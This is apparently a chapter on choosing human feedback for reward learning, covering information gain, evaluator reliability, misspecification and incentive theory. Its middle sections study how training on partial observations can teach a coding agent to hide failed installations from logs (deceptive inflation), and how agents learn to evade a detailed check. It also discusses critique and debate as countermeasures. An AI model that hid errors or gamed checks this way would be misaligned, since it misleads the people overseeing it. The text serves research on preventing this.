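When a developer can choose between kinds of feedback, the best choice may change as they learn. Jeon and colleagues suggest asking for whichever kind has the largest expected information gain. For a reward function $r$ and a person's answer $c$, the gain is

$$\mathbb{E}_{r,c}\left[\log_2\frac{P(c\mid r)}{P(c)}\right]$$

where $P(c \mid r)$ comes from the Boltzmann model and $P(c)$ is its average over the developer's current beliefs about $r$. This is the mutual information between the answer and the reward function.

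Suppose 1,024 reward functions are equally likely, which is 10 bits of uncertainty. An error-free comparison can provide at most 1 bit, by ruling out half of them. If 32 programs are equally likely to be the best one, an error-free demonstration provides 5 bits and leaves 32 reward functions. But if the same solution is best under all 32 reward functions for every task the developer could set, further demonstrations provide no more information. The developer can still learn more by asking the person to compare two programs that are both worse than the best one.

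Jeon and colleagues found this pattern in an experiment on a grid where a simulated agent moves between coloured squares. The reward depended on three colour values, and the algorithm could request demonstrations, comparisons or both. It made ten requests, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 reward functions. Demonstrations were most useful early on, while comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning the reward estimate. Using both gave better estimates than demonstrations alone and took fewer requests than comparisons alone.

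The experiment treated people as never making mistakes and used the number of remaining reward functions as a proxy for information gain. It scored demonstrations by the average number they would leave and comparisons by the number left in the worst case, which slightly favours demonstrations. These choices don't explain why comparisons become more informative later, but they could affect when that happens.

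The rule evaluates questions one at a time, so it can miss a pair that is useful only together. It also gives all information about the reward equal weight. A question about which of four colour schemes the designers like could provide 2 bits, while a question about whether the agent should test its code provides at most 1. If the colour scheme doesn't affect what the agent does, the developer should ask about testing. A developer who knows how the policy will be used can instead choose the question that most improves the policy's expected reward.

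Jeon and colleagues note that it would be straightforward to account for a person's time. If the number of hours is fixed, one simple way is to divide the information gained from each answer by the time it takes. If a demonstration provides 5 bits in 20 minutes and a comparison provides 0.5 bits in one minute, comparisons provide twice as much information per minute.

### How reliable the person is

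Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, challenged the advice to begin with demonstrations. They simulated people with different values of $\beta$, the reliability parameter in the Boltzmann model, and calculated the information gain from the best available question of each type. Demonstrations provided the most information when people were highly reliable, but comparisons provided more when people were unreliable, even with the same $\beta$ for both types of feedback. Jeon and colleagues' experiment included no human error, so it covered only the case that most favours demonstrations.

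Ghosal and colleagues explain the result with a small example, adapted here to an assistant's writing style. Suppose the designers want answers that are either shorter, longer, more formal or less formal, but the developer doesn't know which. Each of these four changes has one extreme answer and four mild ones, making 20 answers. An extreme answer is worth 3 if it makes the change the designers want and −3 if it makes the opposite change. A mild answer is worth 1 or −1 on the same basis. If the designers care about length, answers that change only formality are worth 0.5, and if they care about formality, answers that change only length are worth 0.5.

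To give a demonstration, a person picks any of the 20 answers. For a comparison, the developer shows them the extremely short answer and the extremely long one. The information gains are:

| Reliability | Chance of demonstrating the best answer | Gain from a demonstration | Gain from a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 17% | 0.20 bits | 0.36 bits |
| $\beta = 1$ | 41% | 0.72 bits | 0.49 bits |

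An unreliable person will often demonstrate a mild answer, which reveals little about what the designers want. The comparison excludes mild answers, so even an unreliable person's choice is informative if the designers care about length. If they care about formality, the comparison reveals nothing, which limits its gain to half a bit. In Ghosal and colleagues' own version, demonstrations become more informative than comparisons near $\beta = 1$. They also show that if only one property could matter, comparisons would be more informative at every level of reliability.

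Comparisons become more attractive when we account for the time and mental effort each signal takes. At $\beta = 1$, a demonstration provides about 1.5 times as much information as a comparison, so comparisons provide more information per hour if a demonstration takes more than about 1.5 times as long. Writing a good answer usually takes much longer than choosing between two. Ghosal and colleagues left out time and mental effort, but suggest adding both in future work.

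The developer needs an estimate of $\beta$ to use any of these calculations, and overestimating it is usually worse than underestimating it. Suppose a person chooses an option worth 2 less than the best one. If the developer assumes $\beta = 1$, the probability of this choice under the true reward function is at most $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. If they assume $\beta = 5$, it is at most $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000, so a single mistake can almost rule out the true reward function. An estimate that is too low makes the developer learn more slowly, but if the person makes no mistakes, the true reward function will still be among those that fit best.

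Ghosal and colleagues recommend estimating $\beta$ separately for each type of feedback, by asking people to pursue a goal that the developer already knows. In one simulation, people were short-sighted and overweighted extreme rewards, which the Boltzmann model doesn't describe. On a scale where 0 is the best possible policy and 1 is random behaviour, assuming $\beta = 1$ gave a regret of 0.37, fitting $\beta$ gave 0.11, and knowing the exact biases gave 0.05. But fitting $\beta$ didn't help when people were too optimistic about what would happen next, because no value of $\beta$ produces behaviour that resembles that error.

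They also tested seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations difficult by having the controls slip. Fitting $\beta$ improved what they learned from demonstrations, especially when the algorithm could choose between the two types of feedback. Fitting it made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. This supports measuring reliability first, but the study was too small, and its interface too artificial, to show which type people generally do better.

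### Six kinds of feedback in simulation

Metz and colleagues compared their six types of feedback, from ratings to preferences between features, in ten environments. For each type, they generated 10,000 pieces of simulated feedback, trained a reward model and used it to train a policy. They repeated this five times with different data.

No type of feedback was best in every environment. Descriptions and preferences between features generally did best, but demonstrations did best for a swimming robot. Other types often matched or beat comparisons, which is evidence against treating comparisons as the default. In three environments, some of the policies matched an expert trained on the true reward, but in others, such as the swimming robot and a four-legged one, all the policies did clearly worse than the expert.

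When Metz and colleagues added noise, reward models trained on descriptions lost the least accuracy, while those trained on ratings and comparisons became much less accurate. Moderate noise sometimes led to better policies, particularly with corrections. They suggest that the noise kept the reward model from giving too much weight to pairs whose two options were almost equally good.

Descriptions may have succeeded partly because the experiment was simulated. To produce them, the researchers grouped similar situations and actions into 10,000 clusters and gave the reward model the average true reward of each cluster. A person would struggle to supply 10,000 such numbers accurately. The experiment also gave every type the same number of labels, although 10,000 demonstrations would cost far more than 10,000 comparisons. It therefore shows that all six types can work, but not which one a developer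 should choose.

A reward model's accuracy also did not reliably predict how good the resulting policy would be. For a simulated humanoid, demonstrations led to a policy almost as good as the expert's, even though the reward model's outputs correlated only weakly with the true reward. For the four-legged robot, the correlation was high but the policy was disappointing. None of the measures in this section guarantees a good result from training, so a developer with enough resources should compare signals by the policies they produce.

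### Mixing types of feedback

If two sources of feedback each reveal something the other can't, unlimited feedback from both is always less ambiguous than unlimited feedback from either alone. With limited data, the benefit also depends on how the developer combines them. Jeon and colleagues treat each answer as separate evidence about one reward function and multiply the probabilities, using a different $\beta$ for each type of feedback so that more reliable feedback counts for more. They add that a person's choice of which type to give is also evidence. For example, someone who switches a robot off instead of correcting it probably thinks stopping is better than any small adjustment.

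Metz and colleagues tried a simpler method, training six reward models, one for each feedback type, and averaging their outputs. For one running robot, this matched the best single type. For a walking robot, it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes worse. Giving less weight to uncertain reward models didn't solve the problem. In early tests, combinations of a few selected types did better than all six together, so adding a type can make a simple average worse even though it adds information.

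Evidence for mixing comparisons with demonstrations is still limited for language models. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. One reward model learned from comparisons alone, and the other from the same comparisons plus demonstrations. To use the demonstrations, the researchers had the base model answer each prompt and counted the demonstration as preferred to that answer. The average score on RewardBench rose from 71.2% to 72.6%. All of the gain came from reasoning, where the score rose from 69.2% to 76.8%, while the score on difficult chat questions fell from 56.6% to 55.4%. The second reward model also had more data, so the result doesn't show whether demonstrations were more useful than extra comparisons would have been.

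Demonstrations can also provide a reward without any comparisons. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) trained a small classifier on a few features of each answer to distinguish expert answers from the model's own, and used its output as the reward. They report improvements even for models already trained on demonstrations with supervised learning. Because this reward is explicit, a developer could combine it with rewards learned from other feedback.

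Written feedback is harder to fit into these methods, because the Boltzmann model would need a list of everything the person might have written instead. Ye and Benton describe several workarounds in which a language model converts the text into something existing methods can use, such as an improved answer or a score based on a rubric. The developer can then combine the result with other feedback, but its reliability depends on the language model as well as the person, so the developer needs to measure how reliable each one is.

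## What happens when the evaluator sees too little or is misread?

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that evaluators can see what they are judging and that the developer knows how their answers relate to the truth, but often neither is true. An evaluator may read only a summary of a long run, and may have habits that the developer's learning method doesn't account for. A signal that carries more information in theory can then be the worse choice.

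### A log that hides a failed step

Suppose a coding agent has to add a library to a project. It can skip this step, install the library openly, or install it with a setting that keeps error messages out of the log. Half of all installations fail, whichever setting the agent uses. The evaluator sees only the log. With invented values:

| What happened | What the log shows | Real value | Value to the evaluator |
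|---|---|---|---|
| Installed, with either setting | "Installed" | 6 | 6 |
| Failed openly | An error | −3 | −3 |
| Failed with errors hidden | Nothing | −8 | −2 |
| Skipped | Nothing | 0 | −2 |

A hidden failure is worse than an open one because the user discovers it only when the project breaks. When the log shows nothing, the evaluator thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent skipped the step and a 25% chance of a hidden failure, so the average is −2.

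Installing openly is really worth $0.5 \times 6 - 0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$ on average, and installing with errors hidden is worth $0.5 \times 6 - 0.5 \times 8 = -1$. But hiding errors appears to the evaluator to be worth $0.5 \times 6 - 0.5 \times 2 = 2$, so training on this evaluator's judgements would teach the agent to hide errors.

More labels wouldn't help distinguish a hidden failure from a skipped step. Both produce the same log, and the evaluator's label can depend on the run only through the log. Each possible label is therefore equally likely in both cases, and no algorithm can tell them apart from the labels alone. Richer signals have the same limit, because a thumbs-up, a price and a page of criticism are all garblings of the log, meaning they are produced from the log alone, possibly with added noise.

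A more suspicious evaluator would remove the incentive in this example. If they thought that more than three in eight silent logs concealed a failure, they would judge a silent log to be worse than an error, and the agent would do better to install openly.

### Looking better than it is, and paying to look good

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In their version of the example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can discard the error messages. The agent sees everything, but the evaluator sees only some observations and forms a belief about what happened. The evaluator then compares runs by their average value under that belief, with Boltzmann noise. The learning method wrongly assumes that the evaluator saw the whole run. Given unlimited comparisons and deterministic observations, the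 method learns how good each run looks to the evaluator.

Let $J$ be a policy's real average value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average value to the evaluator. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the policy's runs, counting zero for runs they don't overestimate, and let $E^-$ be the same for underestimates. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with the truly best policy. In one, deceptive inflation, $E^+$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher than under the best policy. When the agent above hides errors, $E^+$ rises from 0 to 3 and $J_{\text{obs}}$ from 1.5 to 2. The definition concerns the policy's effect on the evaluator's beliefs, so it doesn't require intent to deceive.

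Overjustification means that $E^-$ and $J$ are both lower, because the policy gives up real value to make its good work visible. Suppose another installation always succeeds, and its normal log shows nothing. A success with a silent log is worth 6, while a success with a very long log is worth 4 because people don't want to read it. If the evaluator thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean a success or a skipped step worth 0, it values the silent log at 3. This is less than 4, so training favours the long log.

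Trusting silent logs more doesn't reliably fix this. If the evaluator's trust is above two thirds, it prefers the silent log to the long one, but the agent can also produce a silent log by skipping the step. Lang and colleagues simulated a similar example. As the evaluator's trust increased, agents switched from producing long logs to skipping the step, at about the level of trust the researchers' theory predicted.

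They prove that at least one of the two failures must occur whenever training finds a policy that looks best but isn't, and the truly best policy doesn't look best. The proof needs only the equation above. The trained policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best policy, so its $E^+ - E^-$ must be higher. This requires a higher $E^+$, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower $E^-$, which is overjustification. The result also covers direct preference optimisation.

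The pattern in these deliberately tiny examples also occurs in real training. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite a 2017 simulation in which a robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People who watched videos of it sometimes approved of runs in which the hand was only in front of the ball. The paper also cites a 2024 study in which language models misled people who had too little time or expertise to check answers and programs.

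### Modelling what the evaluator saw

A developer who knows what the evaluator believes after reading each log can interpret the feedback better. The developer then treats −2 as an average over what might have happened, rather than as the value of a hidden failure. But many different sets of values have the same averages.

Suppose the evaluator thinks that an "Installed" log is equally likely with either setting. An average of 6 is consistent with a value of 6 for both, but also with −4 for installing openly and 16 for installing with errors hidden. With the second pair of values, the agent would learn to hide errors even though the developer has modelled the evaluator perfectly. Lang and colleagues point out the same danger in their example, where the feedback is consistent with an arbitrarily high reward for a successful installation with errors hidden.

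They describe exactly what remains unknown. Let $B$ be a table with a row for each observation and a column for each run, containing the evaluator's belief that this run produced that observation. If $G$ lists the real values of the runs, the comparisons depend only on $BG$. A change $D$ to these values is therefore invisible if

$$BD = 0$$

and it matters only if some reward function could produce the changed values. Their theorem says that even unlimited comparisons leave all such changes undetermined, along with a constant added to every run. The constant is harmless, but a change $D$ can alter which policy is best.

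Requiring that a reward function could produce the values sometimes resolves the uncertainty. Runs often pass through some of the same situations, so their returns can't vary independently. This is enough to determine every run's return up to the constant in Lang and colleagues' example with long logs, but not in the example with hidden errors.

They tested the idea on four versions of these two examples, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that modelled the evaluator's view found it in three of the four versions. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the feedback was still ambiguous according to the theory. Ambiguity also explains the one failure. The method can therefore work when the evaluator's beliefs are known, but a developer would have to find out what real evaluators believe.

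### Describing beliefs with features

Nobody forms a probability for every possible run of a complex system, so Lang and Forré describe a belief as a list of features and how strongly the evaluator thinks each is present. They assume that the value of a run can be found by multiplying each feature's strength by how much the evaluator likes that feature, then adding up the results.

The log example needs three features, which are a working library, a failed installation and a concealed error. Suppose they are worth $w$, $f$ and $c$. A hidden failure is then worth $f + c$, and a skipped step is worth 0. If the evaluator scores each log, the scores give

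$$w = 6,\qquad f = -3,\qquad 0.25f + 0.25c = -2$$

The last equation gives $c = -5$, so the developer can work out that a hidden failure is worth −8, although no evaluator has ever knowingly seen one. The features make this possible by reducing the number of unknown values. Both kinds of successful installation now have the same value because they have the same features.

The calculation would fail if the evaluator never suspected concealment. The evaluator would then treat a silent log as a skipped step and score it 0. $c$ wouldn't appear in any equation, so even unlimited scores would provide no information about it.

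Lang and Forré call a model of beliefs complete when it leaves no such ambiguity about the values of possible runs. A model is complete if every combination of features that can occur in the environment is a weighted sum, possibly with negative weights, of combinations that the evaluator believes they have seen. In the example, a hidden failure has the features $(0,1,1)$, which is 4 times the evaluator's belief about a silent log, $(0, 0.25, 0.25)$.

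A developer can sometimes make an incomplete model complete by asking the evaluator about more situations. Lang and Forré allow the observations to include simulations made to probe the evaluator's opinion. In this example, the developer could describe an installation that failed with its errors hidden and ask the evaluator to score it. The score would reveal $c$ even if the evaluator never suspects concealment when reading ordinary logs.

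The developer also has to estimate the evaluator's beliefs accurately. Lang and colleagues proved that if no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. The size of those errors depends on how strongly the beliefs separate the possibilities. If the evaluator's suspicion is really 26% but the developer assumes 25%, the silent log gets a score of −2.08 and the developer infers $c = -5.3$ instead of −5. When the evaluator rarely suspects anything, the equations still have a solution, but the same one-point error distorts the inferred value much more. If the real suspicion is 2% and the developer assumes 1%, the score is −0.16 and the inferred value is −13.

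A developer is unlikely to know the exact features an evaluator has in mind. Lang and Forré prove that a different set can replace them if it is complete and can represent every combination of values and feedback that the evaluator's features allow. This is possible when a linear rule translates the developer's features into the evaluator's in a way that matches the evaluator's beliefs. They suggest that a large model's internal representations might supply a suitable set. A larger set is more likely to include what the evaluator cares about, but it leaves more values to determine, so the developer would need more varied observations. The proposal is preliminary, and Lang and Forré report no experiments.

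### Showing the evaluator more

A developer can help the evaluator see more instead of modelling what it missed. Suppose a separate model reads the whole run and reports 80% of hidden failures, but wrongly reports 5% of skipped steps. After a silent log, a report raises the evaluator's estimated probability of a hidden failure from 25% to 84%, and no report lowers it to 7%. The evaluator now values a hidden failure at about −5.5 on average, instead of −2. It therefore values hiding errors at only 0.25, compared with 1.5 for installing openly, so training no longer favours hiding them.

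With this help, a hidden failure and a skipped step no longer have identical rows in the table. A critic that never gave false alarms would need to catch only about 21% of hidden failures to remove the incentive. This calculation assumes that the evaluator knows how reliable the critic is and that the agent can't influence the critic's reports.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, describe three methods of this kind:

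| Method | What the evaluator sees | A way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | A model's list of possible flaws in the output | The critic misses the flaw or reports one that isn't there |
| Debate | Two models arguing for different answers and attacking each other's arguments | The right answer is harder to defend than a wrong one |
| Prover-verifier training | A solution from a model trained to write reasoning that a weaker model can check | The reasoning convinces the checker but is wrong |

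Debate relies on the hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it. Recchia and colleagues describe a case where this could fail. A model may be very good at predicting the next word of a document without being able to explain its prediction. If it could argue better for a less likely word, training it to win debates might reward the less accurate answer.

In a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques. The summaries were fairly simple to check, so the gain may not carry over to harder tasks. To study such tasks, Recchia and colleagues collected long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban (a constructed language), and had experts confirm each solution or mark its errors. On some tasks, experts were better at finding errors than the best early-2025 model tested.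 Newer models may have closed the gap, but a developer should measure a critic on the relevant task before relying on it.

The marked errors also let a study check whether an evaluator who rejects a wrong answer has found the actual error. Most studies of assistance check only whether the evaluator accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. But an evaluator can reject a wrong answer because of a flaw that doesn't exist, and a developer who trains on the written criticism would then teach the model the wrong lesson.

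Lang and colleagues mention the simpler option of combining a few expensive evaluations of everything that happened with many inexpensive evaluations of the log. In the example, fully inspecting a small number of silent runs would show how often they contain hidden failures and how much the evaluator minds those failures.

### Having the wrong table

Even an evaluator who sees everything can mislead a developer who misinterprets the answers. A labeller who answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 70% of the time is as informative as one who is right 70% of the time, if the developer knows to reverse the answers.

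Now suppose the developer assumes that this labeller is right 70% of the time. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, a single label leaves the developer worse off than no label. Using the penalty from the previous section, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer, the developer's average penalty would be 1 bit if they ignored the label, 0.88 bits if they used the labeller's true accuracy, and 1.37 bits if they assumed 70% accuracy.

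More labels make the mistake worse. Ten independent labels on the same question typically include seven wrong and three right. The developer then puts the odds in favour of the wrong answer at $(7/3)^4$, or about 30 to 1.

The labels alone don't show whether the labeller is usually right or usually wrong. If 70% of the labels for a question are "yes", the answer could be yes and the labeller right 70% of the time, or the answer could be no and the labeller wrong 70% of the time. To tell which, the developer needs some questions with known answers. With 21 of them, checking whether the labeller got most right gives the correct verdict about 97% of the time.

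The same difficulty arises when a developer tries to learn both what people want and how they make mistakes from the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner guided only by a preference for simple joint explanations of goals and errors will always have degenerate solutions available. The developer needs some outside knowledge to separate goals from errors. For example, the developer can assign people a goal to pursue, as Ghosal and colleagues recommended for measuring reliability.

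### Irrational people can reveal more

Reversing an evaluator's wrong answers recovers only as much information as right answers would have given. But *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that systematic errors can reveal more about a person's goals than perfect decisions do.

The experiments simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality by altering the formula that a perfect planner uses. Short-sighted people ignored distant rewards, optimists overestimated the probability of good outcomes, and others behaved as if they had more or less control over events than they did. The simulations used 20 small random environments and 64 possible reward functions. A learner then tried to infer each simulated person's reward function from their behaviour, knowing how that person made decisions.

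For seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, at least one level let a learner with enough data infer the reward more accurately than perfect behaviour did. The exception was a bias in how people value gains and losses. The researchers picked the best level for each kind, so this doesn't mean irrational people are usually more informative.

A driving simulation shows how it can happen. A car had to merge into traffic, and the driver's reward function was one of four, so there were 2 bits to learn. When the driver planned far ahead, the car merged between two others in much the same way under all four reward functions. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed instead went off the road to overtake. Converting Chan and colleagues' figures into bits gives:

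| Steps the driver planned ahead | Information about the reward |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 bits |
| 5 | 0.81 bits |
| 7 | 0.01 bits |

Behaviour reveals a reward function only if people with different rewards behave differently. Chan and colleagues proved that in some environments a perfect planner's behaviour reveals nothing about the reward function, while the policy of a suitable irrational planner identifies it completely. They proved the same for Boltzmann noise, which is informative for the same reason as the noisy comparisons discussed earlier.

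This advantage disappears if the learner misunderstands the person. When the learner treated every simulated person as merely noisy, with $\beta = 10$, its inferences were often much worse, and could be less accurate than if it had ignored the behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they haven't considered a larger one further away. A learner that expects only random mistakes will conclude that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one.

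An approximate model of a person's irrationality was often enough. A learner that knew the kind of irrationality but assumed the wrong degree usually did much better than one that assumed only noise. A learner also did better when it knew that a person was short-sighted but used the wrong formula for short-sightedness. However, all the people in this study were simulated, and real people combine many biases.

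### How much error a learner can tolerate

Chan and colleagues measured average performance in particular simulations. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the model of a demonstrator are always harmless when data is unlimited. Let $f(R)$ be the behaviour that the learner expects from a person with reward function $R$, and $g(R)$ the behaviour that such a person really shows. If the intended reward function is $R^*$, the learner ends up with some $R_h$ that explains what it sees:

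$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

The error is harmless if $R_h$ is always as good as $R^*$ for the developer's purpose. Suppose $f$ would be good enough for that purpose if it were correct. Skalse and Abate proved that a different $g$ is then harmless exactly when

$$g(R) = f(t(R))$$

for some change $t$ to the reward that doesn't matter for the purpose. In other words, the real person must behave just as the assumed kind of person would with a harmlessly altered reward.

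Suppose the developer wants the learned reward to rank every policy correctly. Skalse and Abate showed that the only changes to the reward that preserve this ranking are potential shaping, redistribution over next states, positive scaling and combinations of them. Only scaling affects Boltzmann-rational demonstrations, and it has the same effect as changing $\beta$. A learner that assumes Boltzmann noise can therefore be wrong only about $\beta$ and still rank every policy correctly. This result assumes unlimited data, and overestimating $\beta$ can still do harm when there are only a few answers.

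The tolerance is much greater if the developer needs only the best policy in the same environment. The same theorem then implies that the learner succeeds with any person who takes each action at least sometimes and takes the best one most often in every situation. If several actions tie for best, the person has to take them equally often.

In the earlier example where a coding agent can test a draft or submit it at once, testing was worth 5.75 and submitting was worth 4. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ tests 85% of the time. If a real programmer tests only 60% of the time, the learner infers a gap of 0.4 instead of 1.75, but still concludes that testing is better. If the programmer wrongly believes that tests pass half the time rather than three times in four, they value testing at only 3.5. They then test 38% of the time, and the learner concludes that submitting is better.

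These conditions don't distinguish small errors from large ones, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between the learned and intended rewards. This distance runs from 0 to 1, and is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. A model of the demonstrator is robust to a given mismatch, with tolerance $\varepsilon$, if the learned reward is always within $\varepsilon$ of the intended one. They concluded that very mild misspecification, such as a small error in the discount factor or in the assumed transition probabilities, can cause very large errors in the learned reward.

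The coding example shows why. Suppose the programmer discounts rewards by 0.90 per step, but the learner assumes 0.91. The demonstrations don't reveal how the value of testing divides between running the tests and submitting after a pass. The learner might choose −267.25 for running the tests and 400 for submitting after a pass, because

$$-267.25 + 0.91 \times 0.75 \times 400 = 5.75$$

which fits the demonstrations perfectly. With the correct discount factor, the same rewards make testing worth only 2.75, so an agent trained on them would submit at once. If the learner has the right discount factor but assumes that 76% of drafts pass the tests when only 75% do, a similar choice of rewards fits just as well and leads to the same mistake.

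A learner that prefers small rewards would probably not choose 400, which helps explain why Chan and colleagues found approximate models so useful. Their learner considered only 64 reward functions, with four possible values for each of three rewards, so it could not choose such extreme numbers. Skalse and Abate's results describe the worst case, but their definition lets the developer restrict the possible reward functions in advance, which can rule out such cases if the restriction is correct.

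### When the plainer signal is better

A comparison between two finished runs is a simpler signal than a demonstration and requires fewer assumptions about the person. A demonstrator has to predict what will happen after each action, so the learner needs to know how far ahead the demonstrator plans and what they expect. An evaluator who can see the results of both runs and judges them as a whole doesn't have to make those predictions, so short-sighted planning and wrong beliefs about how often tests pass matter much less.

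Whether this outweighs the additional information in a richer signal depends partly on how much data the developer will collect. Suppose a plain signal answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and the developer is certain of this. A richer signal is right 90% of the time if the developer interprets it correctly, but there is a 10% chance that they have it backwards for every question. The developer collects several independent answers to the question and takes the majority:

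| Answers collected | Plain signal | Richer signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 82.0% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 89.9% |
| 21 | 97.4% | 90.0% |

Collecting more answers reduces the effect of random mistakes but doesn't correct a mistaken interpretation. The richer signal is better with only a few answers, and the plain one is better with a large dataset. The plain signal's advantage will shrink, and may vanish, if its errors aren't independent, for instance because the evaluators all read the same incomplete log.

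The developer can often avoid this choice by checking the interpretation first. Five questions with known answers would show whether the developer is reading the richer signal backwards, with less than a 1% chance of error. After that check, the richer signal would be better than the plain one for any number of answers. The check is hardest for work that people can't evaluate, because nobody knows the answers. For that work, a developer who plans to collect many labels is usually safer with the plain signal, as long as the evaluator can see what it is supposed to judge.

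## Can a signal that contains more be worse to train on?

A signal that contains more can be worse to train on, but only if the developer doesn't make the best use of it. If a detailed review includes a pass or fail verdict, the developer can ignore the rest and train on the verdict, with the same result as collecting only verdicts. In practice, the developer may not know the best use of the review, or may not stick to it. Training also changes how the system behaves, so the review may stop meaning what it meant when the developer chose it.

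Suppose a developer rewards a coding agent for passing a check. The developer can use a detailed check, which catches 95% of bad programs before training, or a coarse one, which catches 80%. Neither ever flags a good program. Training on the detailed check teaches the agent to write the kinds of bad programs that this check misses. The coarse check is harder to get around, perhaps because it only runs the program and compares the output.

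| | Bad programs caught before training | Bad programs caught after training on this check |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed check | 95% | 50% |
| Coarse check | 80% | 80% |

Before training, the detailed check contains the coarse one, because the developer can imitate the coarse check by randomly removing 16% of the detailed check's flags, which leaves 80% of bad programs flagged. After training, the same procedure leaves only 42% of bad programs flagged.

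Training on the imitation from the start wouldn't help either. An agent that avoids the detailed check's flags also avoids the 84% that the developer keeps, so it would learn the same tricks. The random step gives the two checks the same table for programs that existed before training, but the checks still depend on different features of a program.

The argument about ignoring part of a signal does work if the developer can compute the coarse signal itself from the detailed one. Let $\pi_w$ be the policy that training produces when the developer uses reward rule $w$, and let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true value. Suppose $B = g(A)$ for everything the system could ever do, as when $g$ reads the verdict off a review. Any rule $v$ for rewarding $B$ is then also a rule for rewarding $A$, so

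$$\max_w J(\pi_{w(A)}) \;\ge\; \max_v J(\pi_{v(B)})$$

This requires a conversion $g$ that holds for the behaviour that training produces as well as the behaviour the developer started with, and a developer who can find the best rule and commit to it. Blackwell's theorem assumes that measuring the truth doesn't change it, so it covers only the first column of the table.

Training also changes how many bad programs there are, so the catch rates in the second column don't settle the choice either. Here the detailed check misses half of the bad programs and the coarse check misses a fifth. Training on the detailed check therefore lets fewer bad programs through only if it leaves less than 40% as many as training on the coarse check does.

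### What the theory of incentives adds

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s, in which an employer can't see how hard an employee works and has to pay according to some measure of the work. Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that the employer can gain by adding a second measure to the contract exactly when the two measures together reveal more about effort than the first does alone. If the second measure is only a garbling of the first, the employer should ignore it.

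A measure can pass this test even if the employee can't influence it. For example, the results of other people doing the same job show how difficult the job was, and so how much of a bad result was due to bad luck. Reinforcement learning uses the same idea when it compares one attempt at a programming problem with the average of eight attempts.

Holmström's result assumes that the employee is risk-averse, which makes noisy pay expensive for the employer. A policy trained to maximise its average reward is not risk-averse, but noise in the reward slows its learning, so a measure that removes noise is still useful. The result also assumes that the employer fixes the contract in advance and knows how each measure responds to effort. A developer can easily fix a reward rule in advance, but knowing how the measure will respond is much harder, as the detailed check illustrates.

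*The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design* (Zhang and Fang, 2026) studies reports that arrive midway through a job. It finds that if a report reveals only how promising the job now looks, paying for a good report gains the employer nothing over paying for the final result, although the employer may gain by stopping unpromising jobs early. If the report reveals what the worker did, paying for a good report can be better.

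In one of their examples, a teacher values a working program at 5. A student who makes an effort, at a cost of 1.8, has a 90% chance of passing a midterm presentation, and one who doesn't will fail it. If the student passes, the program always works. If the student fails, it works 10% of the time unless the student makes a further effort. The teacher promises 2 for passing the presentation and 0.1 for a working program, and keeps 2.66 on average. If the teacher paid only for a working program, the payment would have to be at least 2.22 for the student to make the first effort, and the teacher would keep at most 2.53 on average.

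The teacher can't lose by having the midterm report, because the teacher can still offer a contract in which pay doesn't depend on it. The theory probably understates the value of such reports for training, because the student already knows how effort affects the result. A policy has to learn this from samples, and a mark on an early step can speed that up. On the other hand, developers can usually record everything an agent does but lack the ability to judge it, so in training "hidden effort" corresponds to quality that the evaluator can't assess.

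In 1991, Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered jobs with several parts, some of which are hard to measure. Suppose a programmer divides 10 units of effort between correctness and readability, and a program is worth the product of the two amounts. A programmer on a fixed salary splits the effort evenly, and the program is worth 25. If the employer pays for passing tests, the programmer might spend 8 units on correctness and 2 on readability, and the program is worth 16. If the pay for passing tests is high enough, the programmer spends no effort on readability and the program is worthless. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed salary can be best even if the employer has a good measure of one part of the job.

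This result assumes that effort on one part takes effort away from the other, and that the employee will do some of both without extra pay. The second assumption fits language models reasonably well, since a model trained on demonstrations usually writes fairly readable code before any reward is involved. The first fits less reliably, because a model that gets better at passing tests may also get better at structuring its code. Still, limits on answer length force some trade-offs, and developers do see rewarded qualities crowd out others. The best weight for an accurate measure may therefore be zero, but an employer who can choose the weight is no worse off for having the measure.

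### Doing better by seeing less

Information can do harm only if the employer can't ignore it. Jacques Crémer gave an example in 1995 of an employer who can't commit to a threat. Suppose an able contractor succeeds 90% of the time with care and 50% without it. Care costs the contractor 1, and keeping the job is worth 4. If the employer sees only results and replaces anyone who fails, the contractor can expect $0.9 \times 4 - 1 = 2.6$ with care and $0.5 \times 4 = 2$ without it, so the contractor takes care.

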